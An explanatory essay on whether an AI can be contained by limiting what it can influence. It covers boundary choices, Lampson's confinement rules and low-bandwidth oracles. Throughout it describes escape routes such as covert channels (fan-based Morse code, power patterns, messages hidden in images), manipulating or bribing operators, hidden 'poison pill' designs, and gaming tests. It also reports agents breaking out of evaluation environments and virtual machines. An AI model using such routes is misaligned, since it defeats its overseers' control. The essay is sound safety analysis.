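# Whether an AI Can Be Contained by Limiting What It Can Influence

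## What it means to confine an AI, and where the boundary can be drawn

Confining an AI, also called boxing or containment, means running it in isolation, with only a few controlled ways for it to affect anything outside. The computer scientist Butler Lampson posed a version of the problem in 1973, for ordinary programs that might leak their users' data. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry by Bloom and Multicore on the Alignment Forum, divides the task into stopping the AI from interacting with the world at large and stopping it from persuading its keepers to let it out.

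Usage varies a little. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses "confinement" only for restrictions in the AI's own hardware or software, and "containment" also for measures that the rest of society takes. The more important disagreement is about where to draw the boundary. An AI on a disconnected computer still gives answers to a person, who then acts on them. Some researchers would put that person inside the boundary, while others would include only the machines.

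### Why anyone confines an AI

Confinement is for AI systems that nobody yet has reason to trust. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues suggest that an AI would not need confinement if it had learned what people value and did not resist when its makers found and fixed its faults. They doubt that developers will build such an AI on the first try, so they regard containment as a tool for use during testing and "not a long-term solution".

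Testing can itself do damage, however. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, argue that a capable system that can tell it is being tested will probably try to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested, and will try to take over the test environment if it can. Even testing whether a system is safe to test may therefore be unsafe. This risk is no longer hypothetical. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recounts that AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached systems outside their test environments that year.

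People also want to use such systems, sometimes before anyone can vouch for their aims. According to Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) in *Safety Cases*, a developer who justifies this by isolation alone would have to show that the AI can influence the world only through a small number of intended channels, and that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome through them. They rate the approach strong on practicality but weak on scaling to more powerful systems. Their example is an air-gapped AI that interacts only with a few trusted developers. This meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on what the AI can get those developers to do.

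In practice, confinement is partial. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that it sandboxes only some of the agents it runs internally, while OpenAI requires isolation for any workload that executes model-written or other untrusted code.

### The terms

An AI's environment is everything its actions can change, whether or not its builders listed it. The 2016 paper by Babcock and colleagues illustrates this with an AI whose only objective is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. The AI would start by running and jumping, then find glitches, which it would treat as an ordinary part of its world. Human players have used such glitches to skip levels and run arbitrary code. By running its own code, the AI could set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the game's four-byte field can hold. Some test software copies the score into a wider field before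 showing it to the AI, so the AI could get an even higher score by breaking out of the game console's software and running code on the host computer. Its environment therefore includes the host computer and whatever that computer can reach, even if the builders listed only the game.

The boundary is the line the builders draw between what the AI may affect and everything else. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) formalizes this by defining a sandbox with eight components, including the system under test (U), a model of its environment (E), the boundary (B) and the residual risk (R), which is whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. E is narrower than the environment in the sense above because it includes only what the experimenters chose to represent. In the paper's worked example, a warehouse robot grips a real load inside a guarded cell. The model does not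 represent contact with humans, so that contact is counted in R. Whether a person counts as part of the environment or as residual risk therefore depends on what the experimenters decided to include in the model.

A channel is any path, such as a screen, by which the AI's behaviour can change something beyond the boundary. A covert channel is one that nobody designed for communication, such as heat, timing or a shared file store. Babcock and colleagues want a container to block radio interference that an AI could produce by its computations, and to stop the AI from storing information that survives from one test to the next. Information that enters the container matters too. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists as one weakness of confinement that information about the outside world could help an AI find flaws in its box.

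An operator is a person who gives the AI tasks, reads its output or maintains its hardware. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, defines an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) presents it as an advantage that an oracle can influence the world only through its user. But *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) treats that influence as the remaining problem, because even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers.

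A sandbox is a restricted software environment in which an AI's actions take effect. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends explicit limits on the files an agent can see and the network it can reach, and no access to passwords or keys unless specifically granted.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives a fuller definition, which requires that the systems have no physical connection and that data crosses only when a person moves it. In 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for web security certificates, discussed whether to adopt this definition. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, quotes a proposal to insert the words "or wirelessly". Under both wordings, a person still moves data across the gap.

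### One drug, three boundaries

Suppose a research group keeps a powerful AI on a computer with no network connection and asks it to design a drug against an infection. The AI displays a molecule and a recipe on the screen. One operator reads them, thinks they look sensible and takes them to a laboratory, where chemists make the compound. In the terms above, this is an oracle AI behind an air gap.

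The tightest boundary encloses only the computer's processor, memory, disk and software, leaving everything from the wall socket onward outside. But the computer draws power and gives off heat and radio noise, all of which vary with what it computes. It may also share a backup drive or cooling system with other machines. Babcock and colleagues add that developers sometimes create unintended connections to get around a technical problem. A developer can breach the boundary this way without noticing.

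A larger boundary includes the cables, the power supply and the shared services. The builders then have to list each of these and filter or cut it. *SideKernel* (2026) describes a sandbox for AI coding agents with roughly this type of boundary. Its "south" side covers all communication with the host computer, and its "north" side covers communication with any other machine. Neither side covers the programmer who reads the agent's code and decides to run it. A similar boundary around the drug computer would leave out both the operator reading the screen and the laboratory. The recipe would cross it with everyone's approval, because getting the recipe out is the reason for running the AI.

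The boundary can also enclose the computer, the operator and the laboratory together. The AI's answer, the operator's opinion of it and the finished compound are then all inside. The operator's family and colleagues, the firms that supply the chemists, and the patients are outside. This works as long as both the operator and the compound stay inside. Once the operator goes home or a vial leaves for a clinical trial, the AI can affect someone outside the boundary. In the strict sense, a wide boundary contains everyone and everything the AI can affect, so the group would have to forbid both departures or move the boundary again.

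The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, already defines a security perimeter that includes people. Its *logical perimeter* extends to all intended users, connected directly or indirectly, who receive a system's output without "a reliable human review by an appropriate authority". The entry gives "air gap" as the common name for the place where that review happens, so the term here does not mean a physical disconnection from a network. In the drug example, the perimeter ends with the operator if she can reliably judge a molecule that an AI designed. Otherwise, it extends to the laboratory and to whoever receives the compound.

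### What an AI can affect, may affect and has reason to affect

Having permission to affect something is different from being able to. *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro's paper on access control in computers, illustrates the difference with two programs, Alice and Bob. Only Alice has permission to read a password file, but Alice also has permission to communicate with Bob. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob can read the file through Alice. In the paper's terms, Bob has authority to read the file but lacks permission. Permission depends only on the current list of access rights, while authority also depends on how every program along the way behaves.

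The AI on the offline computer has permission to put text on one screen, but its authority extends to the laboratory's glassware because the operator can do for it what Alice did for Bob. Miller and Shapiro also explain that an analyst who knows only the permissions can answer whether the AI has authority over an object with either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". The answer is "no" if no chain of permitted contacts leads from the AI to the object. If there is a chain, the answer is "maybe" unless the analyst also knows how the intermediaries behave. The analyst can learn this about a program by reading its code, but there is no equivalent for an operator. Miller and Shapiro leave covert channels out of their analysis, so an AI can affect even more than its authority covers.

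The builders of today's agents set permissions for them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys how people define the tools, files, networks and execution environments that an agent can access. For example, OpenAI's coding agent Codex starts with network access off, and the sandbox for Anthropic's Claude Code uses a list of approved hosts.

An AI may also have no reason to change something that it can change. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make "reason" precise with diagrams in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it influences. One node is the AI's decision, D, and another is the score it maximises, U. To test whether the AI has reason to control a third thing, X, they consider a different decision that could affect the score only through X. If this would change the expected score for every best way of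 acting, the AI has what they call an instrumental control incentive on X. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from D through X to U. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a test for the closely related idea of intention. An agent intends an effect if it would not mind acting differently were the effect going to happen anyway.

In the drug example, whether the AI has an incentive to influence the operator depends on where its score comes from. If the score is the laboratory's measurement of how well the compound works, the path runs from the AI's answer to the operator's decision to have the compound made, then to the compound, the measurement and the score. Her opinion lies on that path, so the AI can have reason to write persuasively whatever the molecule's merits. If a chemistry simulation on the same computer supplies the score,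 the path bypasses her. The AI's writing still affects her opinion, but as a side effect, which Everitt and colleagues do not count as an incentive. Side effects can also do harm, since a toxic compound poisons the chemist whether or not any score depended on it.

The diagrams show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and drawing them requires knowing which things influence which. They also take the score as given, whereas people confine an AI because they do not know its aims. An analyst can use the diagrams to show that a training set-up gives an AI no reason to try to influence the operator, but the trained AI may still have one.

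At least one design deliberately separates an AI's reason to influence the world from its ability to do so. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a question-answering AI that is rewarded when its answer turns out to be correct. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true, so the AI has a reason to influence events. The paper's remedy, taken from Stuart Armstrong, is to flip a weighted coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads it and the AI is rewarded for matching the correct answer once that is known, so it can't influence the world through its answer when it has a reason to.

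This suits questions whose answers will become known anyway, such as next week's share price. A new molecule is a harder case, because nobody can make the compound without reading the recipe, so there would be no result to score the recipe against. The group would need to score it with a simulation or some other automatic check.

### The two claims

The wide-boundary claim holds that the boundary must include everything the AI can affect, and therefore the people who read its output. On this view, the group with the drug computer has not confined its AI until the boundary includes the operator, the laboratory, and anyone they might affect in turn.

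The narrow-boundary claim is that a boundary is worth having only if its builders can specify, check and enforce it. Supporters of this claim would draw the boundary around a listed set of machines and connections, and rely on other safeguards for the people outside it.

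## The argument that the boundary must include the people

The wide-boundary claim can be derived from an old rule in computer security by putting a person in the place of a program.

### Lampson's rules for programs

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer wants the results but does not want the program to pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson asked how to run any such program so that it can send information only to the customer.

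Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as the service saving the data in a file that its owner can read later. Others are harder to spot. The service could hide a few bits in the amount of its bill, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program can detect the machine speeding up and slowing down. This signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding will get a message through as long as there is some effect, however small.

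His simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. He defines a call broadly, as "any transfer of control which is caused by the confined program". He dismisses total isolation as impractical because a program needs the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages shared resources, even to read a file.

Lampson replaces it with a rule called transitivity. If a confined program calls a program that the customer does not trust, the customer must confine that program too. By trusting a program, Lampson means believing that it will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

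Transitivity does not cover the bill or the load on the machine, which the owner can observe without receiving a call. Lampson adds two rules for these. Masking requires that the caller be able to determine everything the service puts into such channels. Enforcement requires the supervisor to hold the service to what the caller specified, for example by slowing it down. For the bill, the customer would calculate the amount from published prices, and the vendor could refuse the job, as with a purchase order. If enforcement is too burdensome, a customer who can accept some leakage can limit the capacity of the covert channels instead.

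### Putting a person in place of the second program

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy applies all four rules to AI. In *The AI containment problem*, he gives the example of an AI that uses its processor's cooling fan to send Morse code. The wide-boundary claim goes further and treats the operator as a program that the AI calls. In the drug example, the AI displays a recipe and the operator carries it to the laboratory. The AI has caused her to act, which fits Lampson's definition of a call. Unless the group can trust her in Lampson's sense, transitivity requires the group to confine her, and then the chemists she instructs.

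The analogy is imperfect. In Lampson's problem, the caller receives the output, and the rules do not restrict the caller because the data belong to the customer anyway. The drug operator both calls the AI and then acts on its answer.

Lampson, too, was concerned only with secrecy. He noted that a service can also injure its customer by not doing what its owner advertised, but he set this problem aside. He saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program, though he observed that the customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence. A harmful recipe is an injury of this type, so the wide-boundary claim extends a rule about leaks to cover bad answers. The customer has evidence of a bad answer only if someone can recognise it as bad.

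Masking is even harder to carry over. Masking the recipe would require the operator to determine what the AI displays, and if she could do that, she would not need the AI. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) discusses a customer who cannot calculate the bill and can check only that it looks roughly plausible. This customer can no longer guarantee confinement and can only limit the leak to the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. An operator who can check only that a recipe looks sensible is in much the same position.

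### The argument in steps

The argument can also stand without Lampson's rules:

1. An AI's output is useful only if it can change what someone does.
2. What that person does changes the world outside the machine.
3. A boundary that stops at the machine does not restrict what that person does.
4. Therefore, such a boundary does not limit the AI's influence on the world.

The first premise holds even for some uses that seem to be exceptions. A group that runs an AI only to test it does so because the result may change what the group does next, such as whether it releases the AI. Likewise, an operator may get an answer that merely confirms her plan, but she asked in case the answer was different.

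The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point in 2010 about AI systems confined entirely to a simulated world. He called the ideal case, in which nothing gets out of the simulation, a "leakproof" singularity. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes his verdict that such a system "is impossible, or at least pointless". People would have to observe the simulation to get any use from it, and whatever they observe has already affected them.

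Some outputs give an AI more room to steer its readers than others. In slides on containment, Babcock rates information as safer if the AI controls it less directly, and also if the AI optimised it for a known goal other than persuasion. A record of how much memory the AI used would therefore be safer to read than an essay it wrote.

A toy experiment in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates the second premise. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earns a fixed amount if nobody sees the prediction, but if the public sees it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted amount. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The only public prediction that comes true for this company is 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.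 An AI rewarded for accurate public predictions would tend towards announcing 10.5, which would raise the company's profit even if the AI had no aim concerning the company. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoided this by using Armstrong's remedy of rewarding only unread answers.

The third premise is true of a boundary that stops at the machine, but the conclusion is too strong, because such a boundary still closes every route except the one through the reader. An AI on an offline computer cannot copy itself across the internet, and its reader can do only what she and the people who listen to her are able to do. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that the boundary puts no limit on the AI's influence through its reader beyond the limits on the reader herself. A chemist with a laboratory can do much more with the AI's answer than a clerk who can only file it.

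### From influence to control

An AI can influence its readers without controlling them. A weather forecast changes what millions of people wear, but the forecaster does not control them. To control an outcome through a reader, an AI would have to choose its output to bring about that outcome and predict well enough how the reader will respond. The reader would also have to fail to notice what the AI was doing, or go along with it.

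In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his case on speed. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He expected that the prisoner, over some years of the prisoner's time, would devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters, so the prisoner can prepare advice far more thoroughly than the masters can review it.

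Speed alone does not let the prisoner predict how the masters will react, however. The prisoner would wait about 19 years for a reply that takes them ten minutes to write, and so would have few chances to learn by trial and error. Chalmers pointed out that an AI with access to human writing could work out much of human psychology without a conversation, so he wanted to stop information from leaking in as well as out. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they do not start out ignorant of human psychology.

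Several authors have listed what an AI might do with such knowledge. Armstrong and O'Rourke, drawing on *Thinking inside the box*, mention feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery and answers whose subtle effects eventually lead to the AI's release. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy warned in 2016 that an AI might convince its developers and operators to do dangerous things. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues use Nick Bostrom's list of six "cognitive superpowers" from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes social manipulation. They add that an AI with other powers on the list, such as technology research, could make compelling offers or threats. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes one such offer, in which an AI promises to cure a guard's sick relative in exchange for its freedom.

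These versions depend mostly on persuasion or trickery. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a version that does not in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice, whose job is to turn its ideas into technology that no human could have invented. Alice will almost inevitably carry out many steps that she does not fully understand. The AI then has arms and legs, they write, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" They complain that people often mistake this for a claim about manipulating paranoid gatekeepers. They believe a sufficiently smart AI could probably do that too, but in their argument Alice can be perfectly loyal and level-headed and still build something harmful, because she cannot tell what it will do.

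Unlike a limb, Alice can stop, refuse or ask for a second opinion. But this protects people only if she can tell when to do so, which depends on how well she can check the AI's output. Suppose she asks for the prime factors of a large number. She can check that each factor is prime and that together they multiply to the original number. Every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the AI cannot choose among several correct answers. The AI can get her to accept only the correct answer, although that answer still influences what she does next.

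A drug is different because many compounds could pass a laboratory test for killing a bacterium, and the AI chooses which one to propose. If some of those compounds cause harm ten years later, the test does not prevent the AI from choosing one of them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, warns of brilliant technology that contains undetectable "poison pills". Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligent AI's invention to checking a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick its inspectors. The inference from influence to control is therefore strongest when many different answers would satisfy the reader and she cannot see how their consequences differ.

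The same problem can arise with an action that seems too trivial to check. Babcock and colleagues point out that the action that releases an AI, such as plugging something in, may look harmless, especially to a non-expert.

None of this shows that a given AI could find an answer that gets it released. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it could. In their model, the AI picks one of several outputs, at least one of which leads to its escape and earns it the highest possible reward, so any intelligent AI picks that one. They call the assumption deliberately pessimistic and adopt it because a design that is safe in the worst case will also be safe in easier ones. This is a reasonable way to test a design, but it doesn't show how likely the worst case is. Role-played trials, in which one person plays the AI and another its keeper, give more direct evidence about that.

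### Safe but useless

If a boundary around the machine leaves the reader open to influence, one remedy is to let nobody read the output. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this would work, but say the AI would be "safe, but useless" if developers buried the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar case, in which the operators switch the AI off after each answer, before anyone has seen the answer. The AI then has no reason to manipulate anyone or to give a good answer. Lampson came across an early form of this problem when he rejected total isolation.

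Yudkowsky and Soares go further and hold that people lose the safety as soon as they let an AI affect the world in order to use it. The case of the buried computers shows only that an AI with no influence has no use, so their claim does not follow from it. The danger that comes with each gain in usefulness can vary a great deal from one question to another. For example, the research group could ask its AI which of fifty well-studied drugs is most likely to work against the infection. A good answer might save as many lives as a new molecule would, while a bad one would lead the group to test a drug whose side effects doctors already know.

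Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that nobody builds a superintelligent AI to choose from a list. They have in mind feats beyond any human, and for those the dilemma is severe because the value of the AI's work comes from steps that nobody can check. The dilemma is weaker for tasks closer to the abilities of the people who read the answer.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, was more hopeful. As Vinge reports it, Drexler argued that people could surround superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and then use them safely. Vinge replied in part that any rules strict enough to be safe would produce a clearly inferior machine, and that competition would lead people to favour the more dangerous models. Babcock and colleagues likewise expect developers in a race to reject the strictest containment because it would make them fall behind.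 According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the question of containment has already lost much of its relevance, since AI companies now make every effort to connect their systems to the internet. These are reasons to doubt that developers will keep an AI behind a strict boundary, but they do not show whether such a boundary would work.

### Where the enclosure would end

Suppose the research group accepts the argument and confines the operator along with the computer. The same reasoning then applies to her, because she is useful to people outside only if what she tells them can change what they do. The technician who repairs the cooling system and the person who brings her meals may both hear her opinion of the AI. If the group does not trust these people in Lampson's sense, transitivity requires it to confine them as well, and then their families and friends.

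Among programs, this regress ends when a program calls nothing else or calls only programs that the customer trusts. Everyone affects other people, so a chain of people can end only if it is sealed off or reaches someone trusted. One proposal seals the operator in a room with the AI. The *logical perimeter* in NIST's glossary relies on trust instead, ending at a person with the authority and ability to review the output reliably.

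According to Lampson, a trustworthy supervisor has to guard against every possible leak, so somebody must list all the channels and block each one. He doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. For an operator, the list would have to include every way a text could lead her to do something harmful, even something she believes is helpful.

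On the other hand, Babcock and colleagues note that only a handful of people need to deal directly with a confined AI, whereas ordinary security training has to reach staff throughout a large company. The developers can screen and train these few people carefully, though the AI can also aim all of its cleverness at them. It may also be able to reach others without going through them, for example by hiding messages in the images it produces or in the pattern of its power use. In a set of slides, Babcock treats publishing an AI's output as a much bigger risk than showing it to the developers.

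Some forms of influence spread more reliably than others. If the operator comes to like the AI, her enthusiasm may fade as she describes it to sceptical colleagues, any of whom might also notice a mistake. But people can pass on an exact copy of a recipe or a computer program, and whatever the AI put into it will still be there after twenty people have handled it. A group that could not include everyone within the boundary might therefore be strictest about outputs that people copy and use without understanding them.

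Taken to its limit, the regress produces a boundary that encloses everyone on Earth, so it no longer separates the AI from the people it could influence. Vinge concludes that confinement cannot make a superhuman AI safe, as do Yudkowsky and Soares, who suggest that an AI that itself wants good outcomes could work in principle. None of them recommends locking up operators. The argument can therefore lead either to a larger boundary or to giving up on boundaries as the main protection. Barrett and Baum's definition of confinement leaves room for another response, because it requires only that an AI be stopped from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is much less demanding than stopping all influence. Measures in the rest of society can then help prevent that advantage without enclosing the people the AI affects.

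### What partial barriers can still do

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts most of the case against boxing, and agrees that nobody could consider a superintelligent AI safe merely because it is in a box. But it argues that boxing is still worth the effort, because a well-designed physical box would leave the AI no way to escape except by influencing people. The box would also deny the AI access to manufacturing, which would offer countless other ways out.

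The paper also argues that people would agree more easily on what makes an oracle safe than on what makes an independent agent safe. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an independent agent their own values, but they could all accept that a safe oracle is an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately.

A box also allows other checks. The paper proposes that people test a random selection of the AI's answers, chosen after it has given them, so that it cannot know in advance which ones they will test. If a thousand answers are all good, the testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 are bad. That is useful if the harm comes from frequent errors. But if the AI needs only one bad answer to cause harm, and gives it once in 10,000, a check of 1,000 answers will miss it nine times out of ten. The method also works only for questions that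 people could have answered themselves, given enough time.

Others who doubt that confinement can last still see a temporary use for it. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) responded to Chalmers with a protocol for more secure confinement, which he hoped might delay harm from superintelligent AI while people benefited from it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) ranks AI systems by their potential to escape. According to the paper, an AI at one of these levels could not be confined indefinitely, but people could still get limited benefits from it while it was contained if the software, hardware and staff were all well protected. Chalmers thought it almost certainly impossible to hold a superintelligence in a virtual world against its will, but he favoured starting there because people could probably observe earlier, weaker systems for a while without giving them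 control over anything outside.

The main objection to this reply is that a capable AI would look for whatever gap remains. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an earlier post, Yudkowsky says that boundaries work much better for containing boiling kettles than for containing minds faster and smarter than one's own. A barrier that blocks nine out of ten escape routes might reduce accidents by 90%, but it would do much less against an AI that can find the tenth.

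Schroeder de Witt makes this precise for information leaks. A program with no aims doesn't choose which part of a customer's record to leak, so a smaller leak will usually do less harm. An agent that reasons about consequences can use whatever capacity is left to send the most damaging fact, such as whether the customer has a particular illness, which may take only a single bit. He concludes that narrowing a channel limits the harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender does not reason strategically, the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on which fact to send, or the channel is too narrow to carry even the most damaging fact.

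His argument assumes a receiver who understands the signal and will exploit it, such as another AI or an accomplice. It applies less directly to a loyal operator. The harm an AI can do through her depends on what she is able to do and how well she can check what she reads, so a group can reduce that harm by limiting her powers and choosing questions whose answers she can verify.

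## The argument for a narrower boundary that can be enforced

Supporters of a narrow boundary can agree that an AI influences people through its answers. But they argue that guards can watch a short list of machines and connections, while a boundary around everything the AI can affect gives them nothing definite to do.

### What builders can list, test and assign

To draw a wide boundary around the drug computer, the research group would have to list everyone the AI can affect. That list depends on which molecule the AI proposes, whom the operator tells about it and where the compound goes, so the group would need to know the AI's answer before deciding whom to protect. The group could instead draw a narrower boundary around the computer's connections (a screen, a keyboard, a power cable and perhaps a backup drive), which are the same whatever the AI proposes.

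An engineer can test a connection by trying to send something through it. If the network is off, the attempt fails, and the engineer can repeat the test every morning. No similar test could show that the AI has had no influence on the operator's sister. If she changed her mind about antibiotics, nobody could tell whether the AI contributed.

A narrower boundary also makes responsibility easier to assign. The group can put one person in charge of the backup drive and hold that person accountable if it turns up in another machine, but nobody in the group could take charge of all the AI's effects on future patients. A drug regulator does part of that job through clinical trials and legal powers that apply equally whoever designed the drug. The argument for a narrower boundary relies on safeguards like these to protect the people outside.

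The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make a similar case about AI risk in general in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They object to treating every rogue agent as catastrophic on the assumption that an endless list of risks will follow. They prefer to identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

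Limiting an AI to a short list of connections can help even when nobody knows what the AI wants. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk of deploying agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Removing a connection prevents the damage that an AI could do only through that connection, however likely a failure is.

People may enforce only what is easy to enforce. An inspector could find every connection in order while the operator walks out with a harmful recipe from the AI. The list of connections may also be incomplete. Builders can overlook a path such as a shared power supply, and it would not show up in the engineer's morning tests, which cover only known connections.

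### Small mechanisms that check every access

Specialists in computer security have favoured small, checkable barriers for half a century. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to keep protection mechanisms small and simple. A mistake that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use, so people can find it only by inspecting the mechanism closely. They also wanted systems to check every access to every object and to refuse access unless somebody had explicitly granted it.

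A narrow boundary that refuses connections by default makes the builders' omissions less dangerous. If they forget to list a connection that the AI needs, the AI can't use it and someone soon complains. A wide boundary requires them to list the people to protect, and anyone they forget goes unprotected, probably without anybody noticing.

For some small mechanisms, engineers can prove that the code is correct as well as inspect it. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls each program's access to memory and devices. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a computer-checked proof that a kernel of about 8,700 lines of code matches its specification. The proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates the code into machine instructions) work correctly. It was about 200,000 lines long, more than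 twenty for each line of code, so the method suits a small kernel much better than an ordinary operating system with millions of lines.

Most sandboxes depend on far more code than that. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits on a test of an ordinary virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. The AI model GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out often enough to convince the tester that such a machine cannot hold a capable agent. The tester blamed the amount of software open to attack, and noted that even giving the machine a display adds to it.

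Special hardware might do better. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali have proposed an air-gapped system called Guillotine. Its hardware would enforce the sandbox, and its fail-safes would be comparable to the containment structures of nuclear power plants.

The software around today's agents often breaks the older rules. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares the language model to an untrusted user, and the program that runs it to a kernel. The researchers examined four widely used agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in what the model reads. The agents also checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could bypass the check. Written warnings to the model enforce nothing, because later text can override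 them. The researchers concluded that established techniques could fix many of these weaknesses, but that some things agents do are insecure by design.

Builders can also check the wrong thing. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes an agent that handled gym reservations. Its builders limited which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a particular person, resource and condition. This closes the gap, but makes the list of permissions longer and therefore harder to inspect.

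### How many messages an answer can carry

Builders can also limit how much information crosses a permitted connection. One bit allows a choice between two messages, and each further bit doubles the number of possible messages. A ten-bit answer therefore lets the AI choose among 1,024 messages. If the builders spent a minute on each, they could read all of them in about 17 hours, before the AI answers. Reading every possible 20-bit answer at that rate would take about two years without a break, and every 30-bit answer about 2,000 years.

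A page of text has too many possible versions to inspect this way. Suppose it has 3,000 characters and each carries only about one bit of information, because English is so predictable. The AI could then choose among roughly 2³⁰⁰⁰ sensible pages, a number with 904 digits. The group can judge only the page it receives, after the AI has chosen it.

After 1,000 ten-bit answers, the AI has sent 10,000 bits, enough for about three such pages. A group that caps each answer therefore also needs to cap the total or stop the AI from spreading one message over many answers. It must also count timing, because an AI that can choose in which of 1,024 seconds to reply can send another ten bits, unless the machine holds every reply until a fixed time.

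The cap limits how many answers the AI can choose from, but not the harm one of them can do. "Yes" is a dangerous answer when the question is whether to start giving patients a toxic drug. Schroeder de Witt's warning that a single bit may carry the most damaging fact applies here too. The cap does let the group consider, for every possible answer, what would happen if the AI gave it.

### Oracles with a short list of answers

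Armstrong and O'Rourke based a design on this idea and called it a low-bandwidth oracle. The operators write a list of permitted answers that they believe could not lead to the AI's escape, and the AI picks one. They could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The research group's question about fifty well-studied drugs would fit this design, since choosing one of fifty takes less than six bits.

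The operators then reward the AI according to how good its choice turns out to be. In one example, the list L contains companies, and the AI has to name the one whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the company that the AI named. With fifty companies, naming the best performer earns 1 and naming the worst earns 0.

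Shares are easy to rank because everyone can see how they all performed, but to rank fifty drugs, the group would have to test all fifty. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar difficulty in choosing which research project to fund. They suggest funding the AI's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the AI for how much better its choice does. The drug group could likewise test the AI's choice against one drug picked at random from the list.

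The AI's answer can also change the outcome it predicts, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with profit forecasts. They therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the AI says anything. The drug question passes this test fairly well, because bacteria don't respond to predictions. The worst questions let the AI make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

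Several answers can be dangerous together even if each is safe alone. Suppose the group trusts messages of up to five bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. It might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The inspectors would check 32 possible messages from each oracle, but the two oracles can produce 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem if the group can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would receive the reward for escaping.

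One oracle could do the same over a series of questions if it cared about later rewards. The design therefore requires an AI that cares only about the reward for its next answer. Operators can reward each answer separately, but they cannot be sure that the trained AI lacks longer-term aims. Nobody knows how short a dangerous message can be. Armstrong and O'Rourke also model escape as the only danger, but an AI that stays in its box can still pick the drug with the worst side effects.

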